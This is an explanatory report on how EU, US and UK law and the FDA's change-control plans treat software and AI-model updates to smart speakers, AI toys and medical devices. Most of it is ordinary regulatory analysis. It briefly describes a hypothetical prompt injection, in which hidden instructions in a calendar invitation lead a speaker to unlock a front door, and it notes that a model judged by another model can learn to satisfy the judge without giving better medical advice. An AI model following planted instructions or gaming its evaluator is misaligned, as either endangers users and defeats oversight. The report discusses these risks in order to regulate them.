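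Manufacturers must also test their products regularly during the support period. According to Orrick's summary of the Commission's final guidance, they have to review whether new threats call for new tests rather than mechanically repeat the same ones, and they have to test riskier products more often. A product with learned behaviour needs similar testing, although this duty concerns attacks and not bad advice. The first European standard supporting the act is available, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

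Where technically feasible, manufacturers should provide security updates separately from updates that change what the product does, so that users do not have to install new features just to stay secure (recital 57). The speaker's owner could then accept a Wi-Fi security patch and decline firmware that adds a new voice assistant.

An owner may not be able to keep declining new features. Recital 40 lets a manufacturer limit minor security updates to the latest version of a software product. After a substantial modification, Article 13(10) lets it fix vulnerabilities only in the newest version, provided users can move to that version for free and without new equipment. An owner who declines a new assistant in March may therefore have to accept it in June to get a security patch. These provisions refer to software products, so how far they apply to a speaker's firmware is debatable.

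### Reporting an attack within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This includes products placed on the market before December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026), so it covers speakers that people have owned for years. Manufacturers submit the reports through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform is now live (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

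ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | Within a month after the 72-hour notification |

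Learned behaviour comes under these rules only when someone attacks it. If a burglar hides instructions in a calendar invitation, and the speaker follows them and unlocks the front door, the manufacturer would probably have to report it within 24 hours because the burglar exploited a weakness in the product. The bleach advice involves no attacker, so the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require a report, even if the advice puts someone in hospital. The manufacturer must report that accident under the General Product Safety Regulation, which sets no deadline in hours.

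The deadline is stricter because an attacker who has found a way into one speaker can quickly try the rest. But a bad language model can also reach all 100,000 speakers at once, even without an attack.

### Updating a product after its safety assessment

A safety assessment describes the speaker as it was on a particular date, but the Cyber Resilience Act makes it almost certain that the software will change. With one security patch a month, the speaker would go through 60 versions in five years. If a full safety test took ten working days, testing every version would take 600 working days and delay each patch by two weeks. Attackers could exploit the unpatched flaws during those two weeks, so fully testing every patch would make the speaker less secure.

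EU law requires less than a full test after an update. According to Orrick, the manufacturer must keep its cybersecurity risk assessment and technical documentation accurate after every update, even one that isn't a substantial modification. After a substantial modification, it can still reuse test results for unaffected parts. Reusing results works well for ordinary code, because an engineer can usually show that a patch to the Wi-Fi connection doesn't affect the speaker's maximum volume.

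This is much harder to show for a language model. To stop the speaker from following instructions hidden in calendar invitations, the company might retrain the model or rewrite its system prompt. Either could also change what the speaker says about drains, medicines or a gas leak. If so, the company can't offer the security fix separately from the change in behaviour, because both are part of the same update.

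A practical compromise is for the company to ask the speaker the same few thousand safety questions before releasing any patch that changes the model or its instructions. An automated test could take hours instead of weeks, and the company could add it to the security tests it has to run anyway. If attackers are already exploiting the weakness, the company could stop the speaker from reading calendar invitations until the test is complete. Users would lose the calendar for a day, but this is better than risking a burglary or releasing an untested model.

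Restoring an old version can also make a product less secure. If the company responds to the bleach advice by returning every speaker to last year's software, which passed its safety assessment, the dangerous advice may disappear, but the speakers will lose a year of security patches. A company that keeps the model separate from the firmware can restore last year's model and leave the patched firmware in place.

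## What do American and British law require of AI toys, and why have two states suspended sales?

The United States has no general safety requirement for consumer products, unlike EU toy law, which has one that may cover what a toy says to a child. US toy rules deal with specific hazards, nearly all physical, so a manufacturer can usually replace the language model in a talking bear without retesting the bear. California and New York have decided to suspend sales of many chatbot toys for several years.

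### Testing a toy before sale

The Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces ASTM F963, a toy standard written by ASTM International, a private standards body. Congress made the standard mandatory in 2008. It covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, strong magnets, toxic paint and excessive noise. Other federal rules limit lead and some chemicals that soften plastic, but neither the standard nor these rules cover what a toy says in conversation.

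A laboratory that the Commission has accepted must test samples of any toy made mainly for children of 12 or under. The manufacturer or importer then issues a children's product certificate, which lists the safety rules that apply to the toy and the place and date of the tests. Certification doesn't depend on what the toy says, so a talking bear with strong seams and a safe battery qualifies even if it gives children dangerous advice about knives.

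While production continues, the manufacturer must send the toy for retesting, normally every year. A company with its own testing programme can wait two or three years. The retests apply the same rules, so they wouldn't reveal that the bear's answers had become worse.

### Does a model swap require a new test?

The material change rule is in part 1107 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A material change is a change to a product's design, manufacturing process or source of components that a careful manufacturer knows, or should know, could affect the product's compliance with the applicable safety rules. After such a change, the manufacturer must send samples of the changed toy to a laboratory and issue a new certificate. If only one component has changed, the manufacturer can test that component and reuse the other results.

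The rule defines design broadly enough to include how the components work together in the finished toy, so a language model could arguably be part of a toy bear's design. But a design change requires retesting only if it could affect compliance with a children's product safety rule, and no such rule covers speech. Replacing the model therefore doesn't require retesting, even if the new model gives much worse advice.

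A software change requires a new test only if it affects something the rules cover. Firmware that charges the battery faster could do this, as could a louder synthetic voice. Even then, the rule is designed for toys that a company is still making, and it has no procedure for recertifying toys that families already own.

EU law requires an assessment that covers the new AI model for bears sold after the model is replaced. In the United States, laboratory results for the first bear can support the certificates for all later ones, although periodic tests are still required.

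This could change without a new act of Congress. When ASTM revises F963, the revision normally becomes mandatory after 180 days unless the Commission finds that it doesn't improve safety. If a revision included a test of what toys say, changing a toy's AI model would probably count as a material change, because any careful manufacturer would know that a new model might fail it. A company that changed models every four months would then need three laboratory tests a year.

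### Reporting a dangerous toy

The Commission has more power over a talking toy after sale. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a product within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports any of these conclusions:

- it breaks a safety rule;
- it has a defect that could create a substantial hazard;
- it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

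A company that is unsure whether it must report can investigate first, normally for up to ten working days. The maximum penalty for not reporting is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations.

The last two grounds don't depend on a rule about speech. The Miko 3 robot's suggestion that a child jump from a roof could lead to a fatal fall, so a manufacturer that found such an answer in its records would have good reason to report it. The case for reporting the Kumma bear's sexual conversations is less clear, because the statute defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, and it's doubtful whether that includes psychological harm to a child.

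The Commission recognised the problem of changes after sale years before AI toys became common. In a 2018 notice about connected products, it used the term "hazardization" for a safe product becoming dangerous after purchase because of malicious, incorrect or careless changes to its code. It considered physical hazards such as fires and burns, but not privacy or the security of personal data. In 2021, its staff proposed a framework for judging how AI in a product might contribute to a hazard, but the framework placed no duties on companies.

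The Commission has also accepted remote repairs. In 2014, it announced a recall of about 440,000 Nest smoke alarms because owners could accidentally silence them by waving. Nest disabled the feature through an automatic update, and owners kept their alarms. A toymaker could presumably repair a talking bear the same way, but showing that the repair had worked would be harder than it was for Nest, which had to disable only one feature.

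The Commission may have little capacity for this work. Congress designed it for five commissioners, but President Trump dismissed three in May 2025 and another departed that August, leaving Peter Feldman as the only commissioner. The agency then had roughly 500 staff to cover thousands of kinds of product. The statute normally requires more than one commissioner for a quorum, so a company could challenge a new rule adopted by a single commissioner.

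The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, covers part of the gap. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects regulators to compare claims such as "age-appropriate" with how the model behaves. The comparison also applies after the company changes the model, because a claim that was true when the box was printed may no longer be true. The FTC has also opened an inquiry into chatbots that children and teenagers use. But the FTC can't act on a claim the company never made, and a toymaker can avoid promising that its toy is safe to talk to.

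### The two moratoria

California's ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 22 February. Both target companion chatbots but define them differently.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | 1 January 2031 | Five years after it takes effect, in February 2032 |
| Children | Under 16 | 12 and under |
| AI covered | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs | AI designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship |
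| Who can sue | People whom a breach has injured | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |
| Toys already sold | No provision | No provision |
| Chatbots added by update | No provision | No provision |

The final text of the California law, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that answers in natural language in an adaptive, human-like way and is capable of meeting a user's social needs. The definition mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts three kinds of chatbot:

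- those used only for purposes such as customer service, research or technical help;
- characters in video games that can discuss only the game, and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex;
- stand-alone voice assistants that don't build a relationship with the user or produce answers likely to stir emotions.

Legislators changed the bill's definition of a toy. According to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), an early version covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play by children under 18. The final version covers products designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. A company that advertises a bear to ten-year-olds therefore can't avoid the ban by saying it intended the bear for adults.

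New York's definition of AI companions comes from an existing law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), the AI must simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The word "and" joins these features, so a toy that lacks one of them seems to fall outside the ban.

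That leaves a large gap, because on a literal reading a manufacturer could remove its bear's memory, change nothing else, and sell it in New York. The bear could still tell a child where to find knives or talk about sex for an hour. California's wording is less rigid, and a judge there might decide that a bear can meet a lonely child's social needs even if it forgets each conversation.

The age limits also differ. New York uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which covers products that the manufacturer designs or intends for children aged 12 or under. A robot for 14-year-olds would be unlawful in California but lawful in New York.

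### Who enforces the bans?

California's SB 867 relies on the civil liability in the state's existing companion chatbot law. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages, a court order to stop it, and legal costs. Parents who bought a banned $100 bear might argue that the price was their injury and claim $1,000, but a family that likes the bear has little reason to sue. California makes it a crime to sell a toy contaminated with toxic substances, but not to sell a chatbot toy.

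In New York, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. A company that keeps one unlawful toy model on sale for 30 days could face a penalty of up to $450,000. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the total could be far higher if a court counted each unit separately.

*Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the law applies to online and physical shops. The bill prohibits anyone from selling a chatbot toy, but it authorises the attorney general to sue only an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides the AI companion in the toy (New York State Senate, 2026). A shop that sells the toy could argue that it is not an operator because the manufacturer provides the companion.

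### Toys already in homes, and toys that gain a chatbot later

Both states ban making and selling the toys, but neither bans using them. California also bans possessing one with intent to sell or exchange it. A family that buys an AI bear in December 2026 can keep it, and the manufacturer can keep running the bear and replacing its AI model. Read literally, both laws would stop the parents from selling the bear second-hand.

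Suppose a company sells a Wi-Fi bear in March 2027 that only plays recorded stories. The sale is lawful in both states. In June, the company connects the bears to a chatbot on its server. It could say that it has sold no toy since adding the chatbot. An authority could reply that the company has now manufactured a chatbot toy, since New York defines one as a toy with an AI companion "embedded in or integrated with" it. The authority's argument is stronger if the company planned the chatbot from the start and told buyers to expect it. It has little support in the wording if the company only decided to add the chatbot a year later.

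Laws on chatbot services apply more easily to these bears because they cover the service for as long as it runs. California's 2025 companion chatbot law prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. In October 2026, New York passed a law against chatbot features that foster emotional dependency in minors or engage them in sexually explicit conversation. The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) counted at least ten states that had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar AI that year. Washington's law, according to the association, requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to AI. These duties would still apply if the company replaced the model, but it might not discover a violation unless it tested the new one.

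### The case for a pause

The best argument for suspending sales is that American law does not test how these toys converse. The office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the California bill, points out that the state's strict toy laws address physical harms such as toxic substances and choking, and says a pause would give legislators time to write rules for AI. Children Now (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, says companies should not use children as experimental subjects for new products. The bill passed its final vote in the California Senate 39 to 0.

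Legislators also had concerns that physical tests would not address. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) argues that children under five can't tell AI from a person, and that an always-available toy may displace the human company from which children learn social skills. It also cites a public website, identified by two US senators in February, from which anyone could download thousands of records of the Miko robot's interactions with particular children. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's concern about "dangerous chatbots disguised as toys" that could manipulate children's feelings.

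Testers have repeatedly shown that some toys give dangerous answers, but much less is known about how months of playing with an AI toy affect a young child. Supporters of the pause can treat this uncertainty as a reason to wait. It is also a reason to do the research, but a pause on sales makes long-term studies harder because researchers would have to get the toys some other way.

### The case against it

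The Toy Association, the industry's trade body, opposes moratoriums and prefers further study, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). The association is also writing safety guidelines for AI toys. A California Senate analysis lists the state's retailers' association and the Civil Justice Association of California among the opponents of SB 867.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that the bill would cover tutoring tools as well as recreational toys. Lowering the age limit from 18 to 16 only partly addressed this objection. The think tank also argues that the ban postpones the safety problem, since legislators will still have to decide how to regulate the toys when the ban ends.

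The second objection is hard to answer, because neither law orders anyone to write the missing rules. The first version of New York's bill had a section on an interagency study, but a later version dropped it (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A11144B*, 2026). Senator Gounardes's June press release still described a task force to study the risks, but the law Hochul signed doesn't create one. The legislature could still commission a study separately, but if it doesn't, New York may know little more in 2032 about how to test a talking toy than it does now.

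The bans also force manufacturers that test every new model thoroughly to leave the market, along with those that test nothing, and neither law offers an exemption that careful manufacturers could earn. This makes some sense for a product that can change overnight, because good test results today don't guarantee good behaviour after the next model change. An exemption could require new tests after each change, but legislators would first have to decide what the tests should be.

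### Bills in Congress and other states

Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reported in June that a member of Congress had introduced a federal bill on AI toys. Its chances this year are poor, because it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a broader measure in October 2025, the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. A Pennsylvania bill proposes a three-year moratorium on AI toys, and a Maryland bill to regulate them did not pass.

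Federal action could also weaken the state laws. A federal safety standard generally prevents a state from setting a different standard for the same risk. F963 doesn't address conversation, so it gives toymakers little basis for challenging the moratoria. If ASTM added a conversation test and that test became mandatory, a manufacturer whose toy passed could argue that the states had to let it back on sale.

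### What retailers now require

Retailers acted before either ban took effect. Amazon had removed most AI toys from its site by early December 2026 and now requires approval before a brand can list one. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) reports that an approved toy must have content filters, parental controls and a way for parents to review and delete their child's data. Amazon also screens life jackets, car tyres and fire extinguishers in advance, but not most other products.

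Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Giella doesn't report what those requirements are. Amazon, Walmart, Target and Macy's removed the Contixo Pixie-Paw from their websites after NBC News found that the toy described historical atrocities in graphic detail.

A large retailer can stop selling a toy nationwide within days, without proving in court that it is dangerous. It can reverse that decision just as quickly, and outsiders can't easily check its decisions. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said that Amazon's removal had missed a few AI toys and that the approval process was still unclear. Amazon continued to sell AI companions marketed to adults, and eBay had not followed Amazon's example.

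Approval before listing has the same weakness as any check before sale, because the manufacturer can replace the toy's AI model the day after Amazon approves it. Amazon accepts repeated testing as one way to qualify for some products in its screened categories. If it required repeated testing for AI toys, along with notice of every model change, its rules would go further than federal law. It could then stop selling any toy that failed a test.

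### British toy law

British law, unlike American law, sets a general safety requirement for toys. The requirement comes from the EU's 2009 directive, which the Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011 carried into British law. The regulations stayed in force after Britain left the EU, and they keep the directive's assessment system, with British "approved bodies" in place of notified bodies.

The argument that a harmful answer can make a toy unsafe therefore works in Britain much as it does in the EU. A British authority couldn't rely on the EU's AI Act for more detailed duties, because the Act doesn't apply in Great Britain. Northern Ireland, however, still follows EU product rules, so the new EU Toy Safety Regulation should apply there from 2030, while Great Britain could still have older rules.

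The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers change the British rules without a new act. To reduce the risks that products present, they can make regulations about how products are marketed or used. These regulations can place duties on online marketplaces and allow products to meet EU rules instead of British ones. The Act itself sets no safety requirements for AI toys.

In November 2026, MPs and peers called for the withdrawal of AI toys. J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children, a British campaign group, told Newsweek that the government already has the power to act and has not used it. Under the existing regulations, trading standards officers can act against a particular toy if they have evidence that it is unsafe. Withdrawing every AI toy would probably require new regulations, and ministers would have to decide which chatbots those regulations cover, as California and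 New York did.

Because the 2025 Act covers the use of products as well as their sale, those regulations could require a toymaker to test a new AI model before switching the toys in people's homes to it. Neither American moratorium requires this.

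## How does the US medical device regulator approve changes in advance?

A company may need permission from the FDA before it changes the AI in a medical device, whereas it rarely has to retest an American toy after changing the toy's AI. The FDA can permit device changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which sets out the changes and the tests they must pass.

### The ordinary rule for software changes

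The ordinary rule for changes depends on how the device reached the market, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). If the FDA cleared the device as equivalent to an older one, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use. The rule is stricter for the highest-risk class, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness normally needs a further application. The manufacturer first judges for itself whether a change needs an application, and if it decides that one isn't needed, it records the change in its own files.

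This rule works poorly for retrained models because retraining can adjust all of a model's internal numbers at once, and the manufacturer can then seldom rule out a significant effect. A change that makes a device work much better also counts, because it affects the device's effectiveness.

Suppose a manufacturer retrains its model every three months, and each application takes six months. By the time hospitals receive the first new version, two newer ones are waiting. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns of such bottlenecks if AI devices lack well-designed change plans. A manufacturer might also retrain less often, leaving hospitals with a model suited to last year's patients and scanners.

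### What section 515C allows

Congress gave predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must keep its intended use, and a cleared device must remain substantially equivalent to the older device it was compared with. The FDA may also require performance standards, labelling, and a notice if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

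FDA officials said in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that section 515C covers every type of device and that predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are optional. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes planned in the first assessment. International regulators have also agreed on principles for adopting PCCPs elsewhere, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

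The current guidance on AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It isn't binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise it, and on the main points their summary matches the December 2024 edition. A plan has three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists the changes;
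- a modification protocol, which explains how the company will make, test and release each one;
- an impact assessment, which weighs their benefits and risks.

### Which changes can a plan cover?

The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the company can test. For each one, the company should state how often it expects to make the change, whether software or a person will put it into effect, and whether every device will get the same update. For example, a hospital could receive a version adapted to its own patients if the plan explains which local conditions justify this.

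The changes should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA lists three main types: improvements in measured performance, new sources of input (such as another brand of scanner), and use in a particular group within the original patient population. It uses six hypothetical devices to show which changes qualify.

| Device | Change covered by the plan | Change that needs a new application |
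|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with almost no loss of sensitivity | Predicting a crisis before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with adequate cameras | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
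| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | More accurate detection | A claim of better performance in some children |
| Feeding tube X-ray reader | Better detection and more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |
| Cancer imaging system used with a drug | Faster detection | A new patient population or drug dose |

In the intensive care alarm case, the manufacturer retrains the model to recognise a crisis and finds that it can now predict one. This could save lives, but the regulator has not agreed to a method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again before marketing the new ability.

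Section 515C requires a device's intended use to stay the same. The list of acceptable changes in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) is therefore too broad, because it includes "slight adaptations in the intended use". The FDA may accept some changes to the narrower "indications for use", such as naming an additional compatible device, but it finds most such changes too hard to assess in advance.

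### What must the modification protocol contain?

The protocol has four components, and the company should cover all four for each planned change.

**Data management** comes first. The company uses training data to teach the model, tuning data to choose between candidate versions, and test data to measure the chosen version's performance. The FDA expects the company to keep test data away from its developers and generally to collect them at hospitals that didn't supply the other data. The company must also explain its reference standard, the method it uses to decide the right answer for each case, such as having three radiologists vote on whether an image shows a tumour. If the company wants to reuse test data, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about them.

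**Retraining** rules state which parts of the model may change and what triggers a new round, such as a set amount of new data or signs of drift. They should also limit overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't apply to other patients.

**Performance evaluation** covers the measures, the minimum results and the statistical tests. The company should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. It also has to check abilities it did not mean to change, because a model can become better at finding disease by raising more false alarms.

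**Update procedures** describe how the new version will reach users and how the company will monitor it afterwards. The FDA asks whether users can decline an update and whether the company has criteria for rolling one back. It also asks whether the company will run old patient data through the new model and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters, such as when the new version flags a scan that the old one cleared.

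The impact assessment then compares a version of the device with each change against the unchanged device. It should cover the risk of bias, how each change affects the others, and the cumulative effect of all the changes.

### What do users learn about a change?

The FDA recommends that companies state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised PCCP. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The company could tell users about the change through new instructions or a version history. The labelling shouldn't describe planned changes as if the company had already made them, because false labelling can make the device unlawful to sell.

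The public summary of the FDA's decision should also outline the planned changes, the tests and the required results, although companies may leave out trade secrets. A toymaker has to tell parents much less when it replaces the AI model in a toy.

### An invented example: a retrained fracture detector

Suppose a device looks for broken wrists on X-rays, and its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on new images to improve accuracy. A new version must find at least 90% of fractures (its sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 85% of unbroken wrists (its specificity). Its sensitivity in children must be no more than 5 percentage points below the original's. The manufacturer tests each version on 1,000 sealed X-rays, of which 200 show a fracture, 40 of them in children. The figures are invented.

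| | Minimum | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 92% (184 of 200) | 95% (190 of 200) | 93% (186 of 200) |
| Specificity | 85% | 86% (688 of 800) | 83% (664 of 800) | 87% (696 of 800) |
| Sensitivity in children | 85% | 90% (36 of 40) | 90% (36 of 40) | 80% (32 of 40) |
| May the manufacturer release it under the plan? | | | No | No |

Version A finds six more fractures than the original but raises 24 more false alarms. A doctor might welcome that trade-off, since an extra look at an X-ray does less harm than a missed fracture. Under the plan, the manufacturer can't make that argument after seeing the results. It must record the failure and keep the original version in use. Lowering the specificity minimum to 83% would change the plan, which generally requires a new application.

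Version B performs better than the original overall and fails only in children. The manufacturer can't release it for adults alone unless the plan already provides for that. It could have proposed a device that used the new model for adults and the old one for children, but only in the original plan. It can now retrain the model again within the protocol or submit version B to the FDA for review.

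The decline among children might be due to chance, because 32 out of 40 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 65% to 90%. But if manufacturers could dismiss every bad subgroup result as chance, they would have little reason to test subgroups. The manufacturer should therefore collect more children's X-rays before it writes the plan. Version B would have met all the plan's criteria if the plan had set no minimum for children. The FDA asks companies which high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate, and choosing the right ones at this stage matters more than any later step.

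The manufacturer may repeat a test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, for example because a fault corrupted some image files. It shouldn't keep retraining until a version happens to pass. A version with a true specificity of 84% has about a 23% chance of scoring at least 85% on 800 X-rays. If the manufacturer tried five such versions, each on a new set of X-rays, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly three in four. A stricter plan would require the lower end of the score's confidence interval, not just the score itself, to exceed the minimum.

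### What if the manufacturer departs from the plan?

If the manufacturer released version A anyway, it would probably be breaking the law. The FDA says departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms for a product that a company may not sell. The agency can seize such devices or ask a court to stop the sales.

A company can depart from its plan in less obvious ways than failing a test. In the FDA's ventilator example, the company makes a change listed in the plan but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The company probably needs a new application, even if the device has improved. Deciding not to make a planned change, however, is not a departure.

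### A real update: Fibresolve

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that the company IMVARIA made to its device Fibresolve under a PCCP. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The second adds another type of model and takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the device uses the first version.

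The researchers, some of whom list IMVARIA as their affiliation, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version's sensitivity had to be above 30% and its specificity above 80%, and neither could be more than 10 percentage points lower than the old version's.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it recognised | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
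| Patients without it whom it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The new version passed, but the evidence that it is better is weak. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them. Ten coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. Both versions recognised only 11.8% of the patients whose lung capacity was still good, so the update did not help with the cases that are hardest to see on a scan. The test was designed to show that the update did no serious harm, and it showed that fairly well.

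The other minimum was stricter in practice than the 10-point margin, which sounds lax for a device that started at 41%. The new version had to recognise at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than the first version did, to show that its sensitivity exceeded 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

Testing both versions on the same patients ensured that neither got easier cases. But the scans date from 2005 to 2018, and about 86% of the patients were white. Passing this test is weak evidence of how well Fibresolve will perform with newer scanners or a more varied population, so the company still has to monitor it in use.

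### How many devices have a plan?

The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. That total includes devices with and without a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), so it is unclear how many have one. The FDA said in December 2024 that most of the applications with plans it had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning. Its six example devices are hypothetical, so they don't show which kinds it has authorised.

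Researchers could count the plans if companies always described them in the public summaries. The FDA recommends that companies do this, but it is unclear how consistently they do it or how much detail they give.

### Does any authorised device learn continuously?

A PCCP can in principle cover a device that updates itself in use, but it isn't clear that the FDA has authorised one. The FDA says only that it "will consider" plans for automatic changes, and suggests that companies limit how far such changes can go. Fibresolve doesn't update itself in use. IMVARIA developed the second version separately and tested it before release.

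*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that a device that learns continuously could move away from the version the FDA reviewed. If the fracture detector retrained itself every night on the day's X-rays, the plan would need an automatic nightly test to block any version below the minimums. Even if that test let through only 1% of bad versions, a device that produced a bad version every night would have a 97% chance of releasing at least one within a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). The device would therefore also need a way to detect a bad version in use and restore the previous one.

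### Devices built on large language models

The FDA hasn't settled how to regulate devices that use large language models, and it is unclear whether it has authorised any. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI, which produces new content such as text. The agency asked for comments on how to test these devices before sale, monitor them afterwards and judge their risks. In the paper, the FDA considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't legally count as a medical device.

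The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators have also discussed rules better suited to generative AI.

PCCPs were easier to design for devices like the fracture detector, whose answers are either right or wrong. If a company sold a talking bear as a treatment for childhood anxiety, the FDA would have to decide what counts as a good reply before it could set a minimum score. The FDA asks companies to describe specific changes, so it could reasonably refuse a plan that covered any future model. The company would also have to rent a fixed version of the model, because an unannounced change by the supplier could take the bear outside its plan.

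Clinicians take a long time to grade thousands of written replies, so a company might use another language model as a judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on PCCPs sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The discussion paper calls for adjudicators, including language models, to be independent, and suggests that companies could retest modified devices against benchmarks. But it doesn't say what evidence a company needs if a judge model chose the update.

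A model can learn to satisfy its judge without giving better medical advice. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore proposes that clinicians independently evaluate any update chosen this way. This is sensible for a device that advises patients, although the paper acknowledges that its proposals need testing and that several of its claims rest mainly on preprints.

### How strong are the criticisms?

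A PCCP can fairly be criticised for covering only changes the company can foresee. With the intensive care alarm, for example, patients have to wait for a useful ability that nobody planned. But the company loses nothing by having a plan, since it can still apply for other changes in the ordinary way. The FDA has a good reason for the limit, because it can't judge a test that no one has designed. The limit matters most for language models, because a company can seldom predict what its supplier will offer in two years.

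Critics can also object that companies disclose too little, since the public summary may leave out trade secrets. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, for example, describe Fibresolve's full design and training procedure as proprietary. A doctor doesn't need those details to use the device safely. The results for each group of patients are more useful. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues published many of them in a journal article, but other companies may choose not to write one. The FDA could require companies to publish a short table of results after every update without exposing trade secrets.

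A related weakness is that the company assesses its own updates. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, no official has to see the test results before a new version reaches patients. The company must keep records under its quality system, the set of procedures that device makers must follow, and it risks losing the right to sell the device if it cheats. These are deterrents, but they take effect after the update is in use. The FDA can compensate by refusing vague plans, and if it can't agree a plan with the company, it may authorise the device without one.

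The last criticism is that small changes may add up. The FDA addresses this well within a single plan, because it wants companies to compare every version with the original device as well as the latest one. The talking bear that went from 10 to 34 unsuitable replies in a year would have failed such a comparison.

The protection is weaker when a company obtains a new authorisation. Suppose the fracture detector's sensitivity falls from 92% to 90.5% under its first plan, which sets a minimum of 90%. The manufacturer then applies to add a new feature and proposes a second plan, with 90.5% as the starting point and another 2-point margin. Sensitivity could then fall to 88.5%, below the first plan's minimum. The FDA could notice this, because it asks for a summary of earlier changes and the device's current performance. But it doesn't intend to review again whether the earlier changes were adequate.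 Once it clears the updated device, other manufacturers can use that device as the comparison for their own. The FDA could prevent this decline by keeping the original 90% minimum in the second plan.

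## How do Europe and other countries handle changes to medical device software?

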